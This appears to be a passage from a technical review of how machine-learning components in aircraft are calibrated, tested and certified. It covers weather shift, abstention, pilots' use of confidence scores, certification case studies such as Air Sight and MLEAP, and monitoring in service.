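Klushyn and colleagues had over a million real landing pictures, but many came from the same landing, so they aren't independent. If each landing supplied 500 pictures, the collection would cover only about 2,000 landings. For a target of one failure in 10 million, conformal prediction would need about 10 million independent calibration cases, so calibration tests alone cannot support such a figure.

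Lower confidence levels, such as the 90 percent that would suit a supplementary alert, are practical to check. Measuring the share of correct answers among those given with about 90 percent confidence, to within 1 percentage point, takes about 3,500 independent cases.

### Fog, rain and night

Engineers calibrate a model on data they have, but crews most need to know its uncertainty in conditions that the data may not include. The evidence from aviation is thin and not very reassuring. Klushyn and colleagues tested a system on pictures of several airports at day, dusk, dawn and night, and its stated coverage of the runway corners nearly matched the actual coverage. They then tested it at Charlotte Douglas International Airport in fog, a condition that differed from the training data. It failed in several frames, and the reported uncertainty did not consistently rise when it did. They don't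 report how often this happened.

Even in familiar conditions, the uncertainty estimates for the aircraft's position were less well calibrated than those for the runway corners. The calculation that converts corner uncertainty into position uncertainty uses a linear approximation, which is poor when the runway is far away and small in the image. It also treats the camera's settings as exact. A manufacturer that tests calibration only on the network's direct output would miss both problems.

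Overconfidence is especially harmful when software combines readings from several sensors, because the software gives more weight to sensors that report less uncertainty. Suppose a camera and an altimeter report standard deviations of 2 and 1.5 metres for the aircraft's height. If the altimeter is right and fog makes the camera wrong by 30 metres, the combined height is wrong by about 11 metres. If the camera had reported a standard deviation of 30 metres, the combined error would be under 10 centimetres.

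Studies of road vehicles have measured the effect of weather in more detail. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that the ECE of the Faster R-CNN detector rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, while another detector's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. The ECE of detectors in the YOLO family stayed low in all conditions. In these results, ECE depended more on the detector than on the weather.

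A detector can have a low ECE even when it no longer works well. At night, one of the YOLO detectors visibly got worse at finding objects, but this kind of calibration measure excludes missed objects because they have no box and therefore no score. Klushyn and colleagues also measured calibration only on objects that the network had found. Such measurements leave out missed obstacles, the most dangerous error for a runway obstacle detector.

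*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws a similar lesson from two earlier studies, whose methods did not guarantee a miss rate in new conditions. In one, a detector's thresholds were tuned on familiar data, and when the data changed, its failures were mostly missed objects. In the other, recalibration improved the confidence scores in fog, but the bounding boxes were still less accurate than in clear air.

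Conformal prediction has the same weakness. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that coverage falls below the target when difficult cases are more common than they were in calibration. In the day and night example, an airline that made half its landings at night would get 70 percent coverage instead of 90.

The maker can add a margin for such changes. In *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025), calibrating for a coverage of 1 − *γ* + *δ* guarantees at least 1 − *γ* in service. Here *γ* is the permitted share of misses, and *δ* is the most that the probability of any event can differ between calibration and service. The margin *δ* must be smaller than *γ*, so guaranteeing 99.99 percent coverage requires a *δ* below 1 in 10,000. If dense fog affects 1 flight in 1,000 and the calibration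 data include none, the difference is already ten times that limit.

### Letting the component abstain

The simplest use of confidence is to withhold answers that score below a threshold. Davis describes the result with two figures: coverage, which here means the share of answers that the system accepts, and risk, the error rate among them. The three-bin model gives these choices:

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Risk |
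|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 25% |
| Middle and high bins | 80% | 19% |
| High bin only | 50% | 9% |

The model that always reports 0.75 has no such choices, because any threshold accepts all its answers or none.

A maker can fix the coverage and minimise the risk, which helps if few people are available to check the rejected cases. For a safety function, fixing the risk and accepting as many answers as possible makes more sense. Davis warns that this may mean rejecting most of the data. In the example, even discarding half the answers leaves a risk of 9 percent.

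Sometimes the system can give a more general answer instead of none. In Davis's example, a classifier is 61 percent confident that a vehicle is a Toyota sedan, 84 percent that it is a sedan and 98 percent that it is a car. If the required confidence is 90 percent, it answers "car". This should work well for an obstacle detector, since a crew about to take off doesn't need to know what kind of truck is on the runway.

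A network can safely abstain only if something else can do its job. In the braking system, a picture on which the network abstains is no better than a blank one, and one blank picture in twelve was enough to make the system miss the target. Rejecting doubtful answers can also worsen the calibration of the remaining answers. When Klushyn and colleagues discarded the most uncertain 17 percent of the points found by a small network, its average coverage error rose from 0.0016 to 0.0049 with the heavier-tailed curve. Both errors are low, but a maker should repeat the calibration test on only the accepted answers.

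Engineers can also set the threshold to meet a target miss rate. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) does this for a monitor that warns of unsafe situations during test flights. Conformal prediction needs at least 99 examples of unsafe situations to limit misses to 1 in 100, and at least 9,999 to limit them to 1 in 10,000. Unsafe examples are much harder to collect than ordinary landing pictures, so the stricter limit would probably depend on simulation.

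### When people see the score

A displayed confidence score affects safety through how people use it. Suppose pilots check every answer in the low and middle bins but accept those in the high bin unchecked. Even if they catch every error in the bins they check, they accept the 45 wrong answers among the 500 in the high bin. At the stated confidence of 0.95, they would have expected 25. Overconfidence does the most harm in the high bin because it leads people to stop checking answers that need it.

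Underconfidence is also a problem. Pilots who repeatedly see low confidence scores on correct answers may start to ignore the scores, even when an answer is likely to be wrong.

Davis argues that calibrated scores increase users' trust, but doesn't test this on people. More trust is not always better, because pilots or air traffic controllers should accept right answers and question wrong ones. A calibration test on stored pictures can't show whether they do.

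Pilots won't quickly learn from experience that a displayed confidence is wrong. A pilot who sees two answers per flight, each with a true confidence of 99 percent, will see a wrong one about once every 50 flights. At 99.99 percent, a wrong answer would appear about once every 5,000 flights. No pilot could notice from the cockpit that a displayed 99.99 percent should have been 99.9 percent, so crews have to rely on the maker's tests.

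A displayed confidence score is also less useful when the pilot has little time. The braking system gives the pilot 3 seconds to react, which leaves little time to judge whether 0.87 is high enough, so its maker has to choose the threshold in advance and give the crew a plain alert. When a system recommends a cruising altitude, the pilot has time to consider the score and check the advice. A maker could test whether the score helps by running simulator trials with and without it and counting how often pilots accept bad advice and reject good advice.

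## Flight trials and certification exercises

A regulator has to judge a learned component as a whole, although makers can test each measure separately. Several teams have tried to build a complete approval argument for such a component, mostly in hypothetical or experimental systems.

### What has been approved and what has flown

There is little public evidence of real approvals. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) stated that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. The clearest known step towards approval is the method of compliance that the FAA agreed with Collins Aerospace for its small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The agreement covers how Collins may show that the network meets the rules, but does not approve it for installation. It is unclear whether any airliner carries the network yet. Recommending cruising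 altitudes is also among the least demanding airborne functions.

There seems to be no public record of the FAA or EASA approving a neural network for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report on work from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

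Learned components have flown in trials since at least 2006, when NASA's modified F-15 used a learning controller. Xwing and Airbus have since used images from real flights to test their runway-detection neural networks. Permission for a trial is much easier to justify than approval for service, because a test crew expects failures and prepares for them.

Flight trials are good for finding unexpected problems, such as the conflicts between pilot and controller on NASA's F/A-18, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. If ten flights had no dangerous failures, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that such failures occur on fewer than about one flight in four.

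### Why level D comes first

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) concluded that a frozen network could satisfy DO-178C without any new rules at level D, where a failure has only minor effects.

DO-178C has 43 verification objectives, and only nine of them apply at level D. None of the nine concerns low-level requirements, the detailed specifications from which programmers write code. Dmitriev and colleagues train the network before the software process starts and then treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements. Nobody can trace the network's weights to a purpose, but level D does not require this. The maker must still test the component against its high-level requirements, in normal and abnormal conditions, and on the type of computer used in the aircraft.

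This result depends on how the maker classifies the weights. DO-178C has a category for data files that change a program's behaviour, and a network's weights seem to belong in it. The maker would then have to verify all the behaviour that the weights produce, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network. They avoid this by treating the weights as part of the design. This is reasonable when a failure does little harm, but it adds no knowledge about the network, and it stops working at level C, where the objectives for low-level requirements apply.

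The paper contains no performance figures. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a set of slides from the Technical University of Munich, gives one for a worked example, a camera system that reads airport signs. Its network reached 99 percent precision on independent test data, and the developers satisfied every level D objective or justified an exception. Precision alone is a poor metric for this function because it does not account for missed signs. A network that reported 99 real signs and one false sign but missed another 900 would also have 99 percent precision.

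No regulator approved the sign reader. According to the abstract of the talk, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, no recognised means of compliance existed at the time, even for low-criticality systems.

### Arguing from three properties

The FAA and NASA have been developing another route, the Overarching Properties. A maker who follows it has to argue that the product has three properties:

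- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the product to do.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the requirements did not call for does no unacceptable harm.

Each argument rests on a list of premises, and the maker must support every premise with evidence. General Electric researchers, sponsored by the FAA, have tried this on two systems.

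*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) uses as its test case a battery that powers the flight data recorder for ten minutes if aircraft power fails. One neural network estimates the battery's charge, and another estimates its long-term health. The system must request maintenance when health falls below 70 percent, with a tolerance of 1 percentage point. A failure of the system is classified as MINOR, so it is assigned assurance level D.

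The 70 percent limit is a clear pass mark, but the data are poorly suited to testing it. The networks learned from four batteries that a laboratory stopped ageing once their capacity had fallen by about 30 percent. The data therefore end at the point where the monitor has to raise its alert, and give little indication of what the network would report for a battery at 60 percent. The researchers trained the health network on three of the batteries and tested it on the fourth, which amounts to one independent trial. They present the results only as curves and give no evidence for some branches of the argument.

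In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider a much harder case, a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway centre line after touchdown. A failure could be catastrophic, so they assume level A. They chose this example without regard to how much verification evidence already existed. That is sensible for a study of how to structure an argument, but it means the example can't show whether the evidence would be sufficient.

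The network reduces each picture to 8 by 16 pixels, then estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading. It learned from about 179,000 simulated pictures of a single runway. On test pictures, the combined squared error for the two outputs was between 2.7 and 3.7 by day and 15.7 at night. This figure seems to add squared metres to squared degrees, so it has no direct physical meaning. If it all came from the sideways distance, the typical error would be less than 2 metres by day and about 4 metres at night.

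The example requirement is that the system compute the angle between the aircraft and the centre line. It sets no limit on the error, so an error of 4 metres can't be judged a pass or a fail.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can identify the parts of a network that the requirements did not call for. Paul and colleagues therefore count any output that could contribute to a hazard as a failure, even if it is an occasional error expected of a trained model, and something outside the network must catch it. In their design, three cameras each feed a separate network, and the flight management system announces a failure when all three disagree for ten cycles in a row.

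This gives the aircraft limited protection, because if two networks make the same mistake, their outputs agree and the requirement does not call for an announcement. If all three networks are trained on similar pictures, shared mistakes are likely at night, when the error was four to six times its daytime value. The existing pictures all come from a simulated camera on the right wing, but the design also needs cameras on the nose and left wing.

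Paul and colleagues do not resolve how to assign a neural network a failure probability like that of an ordinary sensor. Without one, engineers can't complete the usual fault tree for a catastrophic hazard. Their report states that it is not FAA policy.

Luettig and colleagues applied both the Overarching Properties and EASA's guidance to ADIMA, a system that identifies lights connected to an avionics computer from their electrical behaviour. They considered it for cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A. Mistaking one colour of light for another has no effect on safety, but mistaking another kind of device for a light could start a fire. ADIMA therefore has a second network that rejects devices unlike those in its training data.

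They showed that ADIMA's development followed EASA's process, though many of EASA's objectives did not apply because they concern human users. Applying the Overarching Properties led them to find several reasons to doubt their own claims. This is an advantage of writing an argument, since people can complete a checklist without looking for objections.

### One score for Air Sight

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, combined their evidence into a single number. Their example, Air Sight, uses the YOLOv8 detector to identify military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft, at level D. They scored each part of the work out of 100, using manual reviews and the share of automated checks passed, and took a weighted average:

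| Process | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 | 23.5 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 | 31.5 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 | 10.5 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 | 9.2 |
| Total | | | 74.7 |

A total between 70 and 80 counts as "moderate assurance", and anything below 60 as "insufficient". The quality assurance score would be "insufficient" on its own, partly because operators found the system's decisions hard to interpret in fast-changing situations, but the strong verification score raises the total enough to obscure this.

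The average can hide worse problems. The detector's measured performance makes up a quarter of the verification score and less than 9 percent of the total. If Air Sight had scored zero for performance instead of 95, its total would still have been about 66, or "limited assurance". A detector that never found a vehicle could therefore be rated above "insufficient" if its documentation scored well.

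Sridhar and colleagues also tested the detector on pictures with added random noise, where it had a precision of 79 percent and a recall of 75 percent. They call the loss of performance minimal but do not give the scores for clean pictures, so the claim cannot be checked from the reported results. Missing a quarter of the vehicles might be acceptable in a surveillance aid, but that depends on what the application requires, which cannot be inferred from the robustness score of 92.

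Managers can still use the scores within a company to see which work has fallen behind. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that Air Sight meets the criteria for level D, but no regulator has endorsed their assessment.

### What MLEAP found about the methods

From 2022 to 2024, EASA had Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis test ways to produce the evidence on data, generalisation and robustness needed to meet its guidance. This work resulted in the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024).

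The consortium worked on three functions, each with its own target:

- **Transcribing air traffic controllers' speech:** at most 10 percent of words wrong, whatever the accent, noise or speed.
- **Finding damage on aircraft during inspections:** 95 percent accuracy.
- **Avoiding collisions between drones:** a network that completely reproduces the lookup tables of ACAS Xu.

These are goals, not achieved scores, and two of them would make weak safety requirements. If word errors were independent, a system that gets 10 percent of words wrong would transcribe a ten-word instruction perfectly only 35 percent of the time. A wrong digit in an altitude also matters far more than a wrong "please". For inspections, the stated aim is to find all or most of the damage, so the relevant metric is recall, not accuracy. The consortium itself questions what 95 percent accuracy means when the distribution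 of the errors is unknown.

The consortium identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, but no method it tested could isolate even some of them. All the methods needed careful expert analysis, and those for speech data gave no helpful results. A manufacturer therefore can't yet use software to certify that a set of runway images is complete.

EASA's objective LM-04 calls for generalisation bounds, but the MLEAP Consortium got inconclusive bounds for deep networks, the kind usually used to process camera images. Its bounds for moderately sized networks were precise. The consortium also warns that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a model with a better score may do worse on new data. Until methods improve, makers of large networks will probably have to rely on a separate test set.

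For robustness, the consortium recommends combining statistical tests, formal proofs and practical methods such as field trials. Field trials show how the whole system behaves but give less confidence about any particular property. The consortium suggests that they may suit low-criticality applications. Its findings do not bind EASA.

### A pass mark for models that output numbers

Most of these metrics suit detectors better than models that estimate a quantity, such as distance. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a Turin master's thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, proposes a metric for the second kind. The exceedance rate is the share of outputs whose error is larger than a set threshold:

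exceedance rate = (outputs with an error above the threshold) / (all outputs)

In the earlier example of 1,000 distance estimates with a single 300-metre error, a 10-metre threshold gives an exceedance rate of 1 in 1,000. The dangerous estimate therefore shows up in the exceedance rate, although it was not apparent from the mean error.

The metric also turns every estimate into a success or a failure, so engineers can use the same statistics as for a detector, including the 3/*n* rule. But an error of 11 metres counts the same as one of 300. A maker could set two thresholds, permitting a much lower rate of errors above the larger one.

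Dalla Corte applies the process to a runway alignment system for helicopters, in which a network predicts changes of trajectory. The proposal sets three numerical requirements, covering overall performance, local performance and operational tolerance. Dalla Corte leaves a probability of failure per flight hour to future work, so the thesis, like the General Electric work, does not fully connect the model's errors to the usual safety target. The process is proposed as a way to meet EASA's requirements, but EASA has not accepted it.

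### How the cases combine their measures

| Function | Level | Main figures | How the evidence is combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading airport signs | D | Precision of 99 percent | Every applicable objective met or justified |
| Monitoring a recorder's battery | D | Alert at 70 percent health, within 1 point | Every premise must hold |
| Steering to the runway centre line | A (assumed) | Squared error of 2.7 to 3.7 by day and 15.7 at night | Every premise must hold; three cameras |
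| Identifying vehicles (Air Sight) | D | With noise, precision of 79 and recall of 75 percent | Weighted average of 74.7 out of 100 |
| Speech, inspection and collision avoidance | Varies | Targets of 10 percent word errors, 95 percent accuracy and a complete match | Several methods plus expert judgement |
| Aligning a helicopter with a runway | Set by hazard assessment | Exceedance rate | Three separate numerical requirements |

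The General Electric, Munich and Air Sight teams all assume that the model stops learning before it enters service, and they leave the conventional parts of the system to existing standards. None of the cases treats accuracy as sufficient. The most complete arguments are for the systems whose failure would have the least serious consequences.

Air Sight's average allows a strong result to make up for a weak one, while the Overarching Properties and DO-178C do not. The stricter rule is clearly better for a safety function, because a detector with excellent recall doesn't help the crew if it responds too slowly. Air Sight's table has no separate entry for response time.

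Requiring a component to pass every test also causes problems. If a maker demonstrates three requirements with 95 percent confidence each, the chance that at least one claim is wrong can be as high as 15 percent. To keep that chance to at most 5 percent, each requirement needs about 98.3 percent confidence, which takes about 37 percent more failure-free trials. A good component can also fail by bad luck. If it has a 90 percent chance of passing each of seven independent tests, it will pass all seven less than half the time.

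A strict rule also achieves little if the requirements it covers are weak. In the runway alignment argument, every premise must hold, but the example requirement would accept an angle with any error. Air Sight has many numbers but a weak rule for combining them. A useful argument needs a limit for each measure that matters and must fail if the component exceeds any of them.

### What service experience adds

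Once a component is in service, its maker can collect far more data than any trial provides, and this data is strong evidence about common errors. Suppose 100 aircraft with the braking system's sign detector each make five flights a day and pass two no-entry signs per flight. Together they pass about 30,000 signs a month, so a detector that exactly meets its target of 2 losses in 10,000 would lose about six of them.

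If new paint or lamps doubled the loss rate, the maker would expect about twelve losses a month. If it investigated whenever a month had eleven or more, it would detect the doubling in the first month about 65 percent of the time, with a false alarm in about 4 percent of normal months. The maker also needs a way to know which signs the detector lost. An airport map combined with the aircraft's recorded position could identify lost fixed signs, but not a van on the runway that the detector lost.

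A record without failures is weak evidence that a component meets a limit on rare failures. Suppose the limit is one failure in 10 million flight hours, and the fleet flies 300,000 hours a year. A component that fails ten times as often as permitted would still have a 74 percent chance of getting through the year without a failure. A manufacturer that waits for failures before acting would probably see nothing wrong for several years.

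Makers can also look for drift, a change in the inputs or outputs from the data used for approval. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it can give an earlier warning. Air Sight's monitoring revealed vehicles and conditions that were missing from the detector's original data. Sridhar and colleagues would recertify the system if the data changed by more than 30 percent, among other triggers.

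They do not define the percentage, and a 30 percent threshold for recertification could be far too lenient. One common measure of drift adds up the changes in the share of each condition and halves the total. If an airline increased its share of night flights from 10 to 39 percent, the drift would be 29 percent and would not trigger recertification. But for a detector that misses 1 percent of obstacles by day and 10 percent at night, the overall miss rate would rise from 1.9 to 4.5 percent. A better trigger would be based on how much each change affects the miss rate.

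Drift can also be harmless, as when an airline moves its flights to clearer weather. A model can get worse without much measurable drift, because the detector may miss a new type of vehicle that appears in only one picture in 10,000. Makers therefore need both kinds of monitoring, along with reports from crews, who may notice a missed obstacle that no automatic check recorded.
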